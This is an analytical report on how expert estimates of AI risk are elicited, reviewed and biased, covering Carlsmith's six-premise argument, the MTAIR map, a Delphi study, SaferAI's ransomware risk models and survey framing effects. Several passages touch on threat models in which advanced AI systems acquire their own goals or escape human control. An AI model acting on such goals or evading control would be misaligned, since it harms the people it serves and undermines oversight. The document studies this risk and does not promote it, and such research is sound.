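| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers for written reviews, and Carlsmith published them with the reviewers' own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave more than 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's figure.

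A gap this large must come partly from premises other than the one about when advanced AI will arrive, because raising Carlsmith's 65% for that first premise to 100% would bring his total only to about 8%. A total above 77% requires every premise to be above 77%, so Soares must have been more confident than Carlsmith about the first, third, fourth and fifth. A reviewer who accepted Carlsmith's figures for the first, second and last premises but still arrived at one in five million would have to give the other three probabilities that average less than 1%. Those three concern how hard it is to build systems that behave as intended, how badly failures go, and whether people can contain them.

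The format let readers see why the reviewers disagreed, as a review of assumptions should. A single figure for the risk would have shown only that they disagreed. The format was less successful at producing a reliable total, because multiplying a long chain of probabilities may make the result too low.

People hesitate to put more than about 90% on a contestable claim. Six premises at 90% multiply to 53%. If someone split each premise in two and readers again answered 90%, the total would fall to 28% without any new evidence. Readers may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. If the first four premises are true, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and readers should judge the fifth in that world instead of today's. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called these errors the multiple-stage fallacy.

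Carlsmith's conditional wording addresses the second problem for reviewers who follow it carefully, but it does not address excessive caution. He also put little weight on the product of the probabilities. He wrote that he mainly hoped to set out the arguments in a way that would help people debate them, not to push for a specific number, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to above 10%. The objection applies in both directions, since a critic could also write the case for safety as six things that must all go right, and the same caution would then make safety look unlikely. Asking reviewers for a direct estimate before they see the premises, as in the earlier comparison of totals, would show how much the format changed their estimates.

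Carlsmith's reviewers all had to answer within his chain, although they could criticise it in writing. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project focused on the structure itself. In the project's summary report, Clarke, Cottier and colleagues (2022) set out to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, using the literature and conversations with experts. They extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers disputes such as which analogies to reason from, whether progress will be sudden or gradual, whether trained systems will acquire goals of their own, and how much safety research can help. It shows how an answer to one question affects the others.

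The project also built a software version into which people can enter their own probabilities. Two people who disagree about the total could use it to find out which earlier question divides them, without having to settle that question. MTAIR therefore reviews which assumptions exist and how they connect, more than whether they are right. The drawback is the number of estimates required. SaferAI's panel needed 50 for one fairly narrow scenario, and a map of an entire debate would need far more before anyone could calculate with it.

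### Twenty-four risks and no shared model

The largest of these exercises asked experts only to estimate outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025, which 214 of 272 participants completed. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to the use of AI in weapons, and each expert rated the severity only of risks within their expertise. For each of those risks, the expert divided 100% probability among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, once assuming that organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

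In the first scenario, the panel's average put at least a 10% chance on a catastrophic outcome for 18 of the 24 risks. In the second, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These are the five that the panel rated most severe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
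| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how widely the panelists' opinions varied or where the true risk lies.

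What the percentages mean depends heavily on the severity scale. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved any of the following: more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The scale therefore equates a million deaths with $100bn, or $100,000 a death. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the word "catastrophic" suggests. According to Murray and colleagues, cyber crime is already estimated to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An expert who expects AI to add a modest fraction to that over five years could put a high probability on catastrophe from cyber attacks without expecting any deaths.

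Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying that experts may have concentrated on whichever type of harm was easiest to picture, and that the harms that define each level may not be equally severe. They warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line, which they chose as a reference point. The levels are also very wide. The level below catastrophic covers up to a million deaths, or losses of $100m to $10bn, so the invented model's $358m a year would be in the same class as hundreds of thousands of deaths. A loss of $50bn appears to fall between that level and catastrophic.

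Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning about 800 million deaths, by 2030.

Neither scenario is a forecast. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities assumes that nobody takes further measures. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would average the two figures, which gives about 17%. The experts also did not all imagine the same "pragmatic" measures. One may have pictured voluntary testing and another strict licensing. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, because a figure such as a share of national income might have anchored the experts without meaning much to them. They accept that the short description added noise.

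For that reason, the drop from 21.5% to 12% is a poor measure of what any particular policy would achieve. The largest drops came where the first figure was highest. This might be because experts think those risks are easier to reduce, because work on them has already begun, or because a high figure has further to fall. The study's design cannot separate these explanations.

The risks also should not be combined as if they were independent, because the categories overlap and one event could set off several others. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability and caution readers not to infer a high one.

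The panel agreed more readily on who should act. It gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable. The study counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of answers lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those of "moderately vulnerable". These are partly judgements about duty, which later events could not prove wrong.

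Rephrasing the question changed the order of the risks. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth out of 24, compared with 20th by severity. For this question, experts were also judging risks outside their own field. The main results exclude harm to AI systems themselves, because the severity scale did not cover it and experts did not know how to answer the question about it.

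The study is still useful as a survey, and a government deciding which risks to examine first could reasonably start with its list. But it can't serve as a review, because the experts shared no model. If one expert gave a risk 5% and another gave it 40%, their written reasons might help explain the gap, but there would be no step in a shared model to correct and no total to recalculate. Two experts could also both give 20% while expecting different chains of events.

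### Who has checked a developer's model?

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cyber security, risk modelling and governance discussed how AI risk models should work. The experts reviewed the method and produced no estimates. They did not agree on a standard for validating models that nobody can yet compare with outcomes.

They did propose some partial checks. Modellers can vary each parameter to see how far the total moves, and check whether the most important parameters stay the same when different people supply the inputs. Both checks test a model's stability, but a stable model can still be wrong. A third proposal was to test single components against trials of AI assistance. For SaferAI's pilot, a realistic trial of the one step could show whether group A's 72% or group B's 38% was closer to the truth.

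Participants doubted the value of adding detail to models while there is so little evidence. A more detailed model may look more accurate only because it contains more numbers, and its total may depend on assumptions that nobody has good grounds for. This concern is relevant to the nine cyber models because some of their parameters, such as those involving deceiving people, had no closely matching benchmark.

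Some workshop participants wanted AI developers to build at least the baseline risk models, and outside evaluators to validate, challenge or extend them using their own information. Evaluators need their own information because, if they see only the evidence that the developer selected, they can find errors in reasoning but will probably miss an attack route that the developer never considered. Developers may have reasons to keep quiet about a risk they have found but not yet reduced, so participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose one in good faith. Participants also thought that a model's structure might often be more useful to publish widely than its exact values, and less sensitive.

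SaferAI grades the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they will manage severe risks, and one of its criteria is third-party validation of the company's risk models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and none got more than 35% across all criteria combined.

A company does not meet the validation criterion by consulting outside experts while it builds its models. The same specialist might both advise and validate, but an adviser typically answers the questions the company chooses to ask, and the company decides which suggestions to adopt. Unless someone later examines the finished model, outsiders don't know whether the advice changed anything or whether the parts no adviser saw are sound. A validator has to be able to examine the whole model and its evidence, and to report that the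 model is not good enough.

SaferAI's own models would have trouble meeting this standard based on the reviews described so far. Specialists helped choose the scenarios, and each baseline had a single reviewer, whose corrections were usually accepted. At least three named participants in the pilot by Murray and colleagues (Asher Brass, Omer Nevo and Adam Swanda) also co-wrote the nine-model report. SaferAI lists the names openly. An outside body would still have to search the finished ransomware model for anything the nine experts and the reviewer had missed.

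## How is expert judgement about AI biased?

Experts are biased if their answers depend on something irrelevant, such as the format of the question, or if they are consistently wrong in the same direction. The two groups in SaferAI's pilot gave different figures for the same parameter, but they had a legitimate reason to disagree because they had heard different arguments. On AI questions, researchers have studied the effects of question wording, how fast experts expect AI to improve, and who agrees to answer. Overconfidence, anchoring and the tendency to judge detailed scenarios too likely are well known from general psychology, but there is much less evidence of how strongly they affect AI experts.

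### Tasks, occupations and the form of the question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence, and separately when they will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the dates from the first three surveys, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the response rate for 2016. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, and the figures used here for that survey come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

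| Date of answers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 21% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 17% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 15% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 10% |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first might well have led them to give a later date.

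Forecasts also depend on whether a question fixes the year or the probability. In a 2023 survey, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half estimated the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years. Respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

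The published date of 2047 combines the two halves, so it matches neither. To produce it, the analysts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Both steps require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

Estimates of risk also depend on the question's format. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that these respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. All respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example,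 was again 5%, but the mean was 9%.

The median can also mislead by making a small shift in opinion look large. It doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10% went from 47% to 51%, with the 2024 figure covering three versions of the question. Many people seem to choose round numbers like 5% and 10%, so this rise of about four percentage points was enough to move the median from one to the other. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

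Review organisers can ask about the most important parameters in two forms. For entry 3 of the invented register, they could ask how many groups will be active after 12 months and, later in the session, how many months it will take to reach 300 groups. A panel of nine is too small to split, so every expert should answer both. If someone's two answers conflict, the facilitator can point this out and let them decide which answer they believe.

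### Misjudging the pace of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists or superforecasters, meaning people with a record of accurate forecasting. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that came true, as reported in the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

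| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in language models was behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

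The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own field.

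AI researchers have also been too optimistic at times, at least judging by later respondents' forecasts. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 of 18 specific tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey to become possible later than the 2016 respondents had expected.

The institute has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's members also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

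The evidence does not support correcting for these underestimates by raising every expert estimate of AI risk. The underestimates were of benchmark scores, and a higher score does not translate directly into more harm. The institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

A better remedy is to keep the pace of AI out of the parameter, as SaferAI does by tying each estimate to a task that an AI system can solve. If AI then improves faster than expected, the estimate for that task still applies, although it will be needed sooner. The organisers can forecast separately when such a system will arrive. They should start that forecast from a simple trend and require any expert who departs from it to explain why. In the tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the group median beat an algorithm that extended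 the current trend, although the median was much more accurate than the typical individual.

### Who answers, and who pays them

The choice of experts affected the results of a well-known early survey, run by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad human-like ability. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The median estimate for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates. People who think such machines are far off have less reason to attend a conference about building them.

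The effect can be much larger for estimates of risk. When people at a public event at Harvard answered a version of AI Impacts' question about extinction, their median before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection in the audience. The wording also differed slightly, the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

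AI Impacts avoids hand-picking its survey recipients by contacting every author it can find from its chosen venues, but most of them don't reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers with little concern about AI may not have opened the survey. The review of AGI forecasting raises a different possibility, that such surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

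Grace and colleagues tried to limit and measure selection bias in their 2023 survey. They described the topic vaguely in the invitation, paid respondents $50, and compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Most of the traits they compared had no significant association with people's answers, but women expected less extreme outcomes, and researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of such machines, so people with a longstanding interest in the question did not dominate the survey. However, respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

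These checks make a large bias less likely, but they rely on facts that anyone can look up, which don't include how worried a researcher is. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited answered the fourth survey. Suppose that 30% of those who didn't answer would have put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who did. The share for everyone invited would then be about 32%, and the median risk estimate would be below 10%. The response data cannot rule this out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) defends the method and says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust it is.

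An expert's employer could affect their views. A company gains if customers believe its AI is powerful and regulators believe it is safe, while a safety organisation can raise money more easily if people take the danger seriously. Critics have raised the same concern about the people who run surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links AI Impacts' survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity, and objects to how the survey framed the question. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the reviews of Carlsmith's argument, helped fund the survey.

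There is little evidence on how much working for an AI company affects experts' judgement. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the fourth survey because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), a Czech news report, describes a series of filmed interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research held with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety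 teams are over-represented, so the interviews cannot show what laboratory staff in general believe.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. The share was about the same in universities and in industry, but most industry researchers do not work at frontier laboratories, so the result may not hold for those who do. Even a clear difference between employers would be hard to interpret, because people who expect powerful AI soon may be more likely to join a company trying to build it, and people who fear it may be more likely to join a safety organisation.

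People who think a benchmark has no bearing on crime have little reason to spend hours making estimates based on it, so the nine specialists on SaferAI's ransomware panel may have had more faith in the benchmark than the 34 others it approached. Organisers can get some indication of this by replying to each refusal with one question, such as "Do you think this exercise is a useful guide to real attacks?" This is easier with a small panel than with a large survey. Organisers can also publish the estimates by type of employer, so that readers can see whether the company's own staff are lowering a figure.

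### Overconfidence

In a 1969 experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of various quantities. More than 40% of the true values fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. Calibration scores collected by Hanea and Nane showed that experts in other fields often do badly too.

The tournament is the closest thing to a test of overconfidence among AI experts. Both groups gave low probabilities to results that then occurred, as overconfident forecasters would, but the four AI results were too closely related to yield a calibration score. Overconfidence about the steps of an attack is even harder to measure, because almost none of the true values are known.

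Overconfidence could have a large effect on a risk model. Suppose a panel's answers imply a 90% range of $179m to $716m for the invented model's total, a factor of two either side of $358m. If the panel were as overconfident as the expert in the earlier worked example, whose 90% ranges contained only half of the true values, a well-calibrated 90% range would be about 2.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale (assuming a lognormal distribution). It would run from about $66m to $1.9bn, and a regulator with a limit of $300m would learn very little from it.

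The usual precautions, such as asking for the extremes first, aim to widen experts' ranges. Facilitators can also ask each expert to suppose that the true value turned out to be above their upper limit, and to explain how that happened. An expert who quickly thinks of a plausible explanation should raise the limit.

### Anchoring on the modeller's figure

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, a gap equal to 36% of the difference between the anchors, even though everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. Experts reviewing a colleague's risk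 model may anchor on its figures too, since those look far more relevant than a number from a wheel.

In the earlier example of reasonable parts and a wrong total, all seven of the analysts' figures were 1.3 times the correct values. Suppose that reviewers would give the correct values on their own, but that seeing each figure moves their answer 36% of the way towards it. They would lower every figure, and the analysts might feel that the review had been rigorous, but each figure would still be about 11% too high and the total would be about twice the correct value.

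On AI questions, the way a question is asked can greatly change the public's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. *A major flaw* (2025) reports that the median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The format changed and the examples were added at the same time, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Grace and colleagues, who discuss the same experiment, think that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, but that their knowledge and training in mathematics may make them less susceptible.

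None of this tests what happens when an AI expert reviews a modeller's figure. SaferAI worried that its finished baseline models had influenced the reviewers, but it had no comparison group. A test would be fairly easy to run. For each of 20 parameters, the organisers could show five of ten reviewers a value from the top of the plausible range and the other five a value from the bottom, then reveal the procedure before anyone used the results. They could see how closely the reviewers' answers followed the values shown, and so roughly how much to trust an approval. Until someone runs this test, the obvious safeguard is to ask reviewers for a private estimate before showing them the model's figure.

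### The pull of detailed scenarios

Adding details to a story can't make it more probable, because more things have to be true. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability.

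AI Impacts' 2023 survey happens to contain a similar comparison. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI systems. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. But 51% of those asked about control gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. In samples of this size, that difference could be due to chance, so the result is consistent with the classic finding but is only weak evidence for it.

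*Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Taken literally, the scenario requires all of these, so it cannot be more likely than its least likely part. An expert who gives new cancer cures a 5% chance should give "rapid" progress 5% at most. But experts may have chosen the scenario closest to what they expected, in which case 23% is not the chance that all these things will happen. One reader argued that the announcement misreported the panel's answers.

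In a risk model, this bias can push estimates in the opposite direction from the multiple-stage fallacy. A vivid account of an attack may raise an expert's estimate for the whole scenario, while a long list of steps may lower the product of the step probabilities. Organisers can ask for the chance of the general event before describing any particular route to it. If an expert then gives the particular route a higher chance, the facilitator can point out that the two answers cannot both be right.

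### Differences that are not bias

Some of these gaps may not come from faulty judgement. A researcher could think that a surgeon's job involves more than a list of surgical tasks, in which case the two dates in AI Impacts' surveys describe different events. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, following the release of ChatGPT, and people should change their forecasts when they see new evidence.

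The definition of a risk can even change which of two groups considers it more likely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. But in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100bn of damage by the end of 2050, while the experts gave 62%. The superforecasters seem to doubt the extreme outcome in particular. Such differences also appear among people who answer carefully. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who worked together to find the forecasting questions that would most change their minds. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at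 0.12%.

Different professions also see different evidence. National security professionals surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) gave 2032 as their median best guess for AGI. That is ten years before the date in AI Impacts' latest survey for machines that can do every task. The national security professionals may know something that academic researchers do not, but the two surveys used different definitions, and AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024.

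Surveys of what researchers want are also hard to compare, because their timing and wording differ. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34% chose faster progress. Opinion may have changed since 2024, the two surveys may have reached different people, or researchers may answer the two questions differently.

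Organisers can often find out which kind of difference they are dealing with by giving everyone the same definition and evidence and seeing whether the gap closes. In the invented session on entry 9, one of the two low answers came from a misreading and disappeared. The investigator's answer stayed low because she based it on attacks she had studied. If the organisers had adjusted her figure upwards because experts tend to underestimate AI, they would have removed the panel's only first-hand evidence.

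## Do reviewers notice wrong or missing assumptions?

A reviewer's approval of an assumption is informative only if the same reviewer would probably have objected to a faulty one. The detection rate is the share of faulty assumptions that a reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound assumptions that they object to. Both rates are 0% for a reviewer who approves everything and 100% for one who objects to everything, and analysts learn nothing about the assumptions from either reviewer.

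Suppose 20 of a model's 100 assumptions are faulty. A careful reviewer objects to 16 of the faulty ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 76 assumptions the reviewer approves, 4 are faulty, so an approved assumption has about a 5% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% before the review. The table compares this reviewer with two others.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a fault after approval | Chance of a fault after an objection |
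|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| Lenient | 37% | 10% | 15% | 48% |
| Hard to please | 90% | 80% | 11% | 22% |

The hard-to-please reviewer catches the most faults, but 64 of their 82 objections are to sound assumptions. Analysts who acted on every objection would replace many good figures.

### Three altered estimates

SaferAI has tried to measure directly whether reviewers notice wrong values. Murray and colleagues took a model of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm and altered three of the twelve probabilities that an expert was about to review. They rewrote the reasoning behind each altered probability to match. They warned the expert that the scenario might contain deliberately falsified values, but gave no other details.

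Each estimate had a most likely value and a 90% range. The three altered steps were execution (running the attackers' code on the firm's machines), privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) and collection (gathering confidential files to use for extortion).

| Step | Original estimate | Altered estimate | Expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% (40–80%) |
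| Privilege escalation | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | "A little high, too" |
| Collection | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle, because someone has to review the audit logs, and about 60% of the data is often enough for extortion |

The false reasoning was fairly convincing. For execution, both versions said that 6% of security alerts concerned suspicious scripts, but the altered version presented this as a sign that defenders rarely notice scripts. The expert's comments still leaned towards the original value all three times. Murray and colleagues conclude that, at least for cyber attacks, their review process works as planned.

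Three detections are too few to support that conclusion. A reviewer who catches only 37% of errors, like the lenient reviewer in the first table, would still catch three out of three about one time in 20, so 37% is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A reviewer would have to catch ten out of ten to raise the lower end to 74%, and 29 out of 29 to raise it to 90%.

The comments also vary in strength. On collection, the expert gave a reason that contradicts the false figure. On privilege escalation, he said only that the estimates felt a little high, which suggests a value closer to the false 90% than to the original 70%. An analyst who did not know about the alteration might have lowered the figure only to 85%. On execution, the expert's 60% goes most of the way back to the original 50%. The remaining gap could reflect his real opinion, or the false figure may have anchored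 him.

Murray and colleagues do not report what he said about the nine unaltered estimates, so nobody can calculate his false-alarm rate. The result is impressive if he objected to nothing else, but much less so if he objected to almost everything. The next table gives the probability that someone picking entries at random would include all three altered ones.

| Entries objected to, out of 12 | Chance of including all three altered ones |
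|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 9 | 38% |
| 12 | 100% |

He also got the direction of all three alterations right, and they did not all go the same way. This is some evidence of skill even if he objected to all twelve entries, because someone guessing whether each entry was too high or too low would get those three directions right one time in eight.

The warning probably helped him, since an ordinary reviewer has no reason to suspect the figures. The original values were also uncertain, as SaferAI had marked the evidence for all three as weak. The test therefore measured whether an outside expert would prefer SaferAI's estimate to a distorted one, and it would not have revealed an error that he and SaferAI shared.

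All three planted errors were wrong values, so the expert only had to read a number and its reasoning and notice that something was wrong. To notice a missing step or route, a reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page.

### The car that won't start

People are much worse at noticing what is missing, according to a series of experiments on fault trees. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed participants a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some saw the full tree, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone read that the listed categories probably did not cover all possibilities, and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

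If people allowed for the removed branches, they should have added those branches' share to "all other problems" in the shorter tree. A later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the results for students and for professional car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the shorter tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shorter tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the missing branches |
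|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The full-tree figures come from 93 other participants and 13 other mechanics. People gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. The first group of students, for example, assigned 43% to the battery, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree.

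Expertise seems to help people notice omissions, but not nearly enough. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, though their figures suggest the mechanics did slightly better than that. Mechanics who saw the full tree assigned about 38 percentage points to the branches missing from the shorter one, and mechanics who saw the shorter tree moved about 41% of that amount to "other". Students with the same shorter tree moved only 16%. The comparison is rough because there were so few mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by omissions, although they too failed to adjust completely.

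Nobody in these experiments checked the answers against breakdown records. The "right" figure for each shorter tree comes from other people's answers about the full tree, so the results show that the groups' answers were inconsistent with each other, but not which were closer to the truth.

A second study found the same insensitivity. It also found that people who saw a shorter tree thought cars were less likely to fail to start at all, which is more worrying for risk models. This is another reason to ask reviewers for a direct estimate of the total before they see the model. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that dividing a branch in two made people see it as more important. An attack route with three entries in an assumption register could look more serious than one with a single entry, only because the analysts divided it more finely.

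Psychologists have argued about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate three explanations:

- Availability: causes that are not on the page come to mind less easily.
- Ambiguity: people file a removed cause under one of the remaining branches. Someone might blame the battery for what the full tree would call a starting-system fault.
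- Credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

How the organiser of a review should respond depends on which explanation applies. Ambiguity is fairly harmless, because a reviewer who has counted a route as part of an existing step has not forgotten it, and a short conversation would reveal this. A reviewer who trusts the analysts too much needs to be told how they compiled their list and how long they spent on it. The reviewer needs help remembering missing routes only when the problem is availability.

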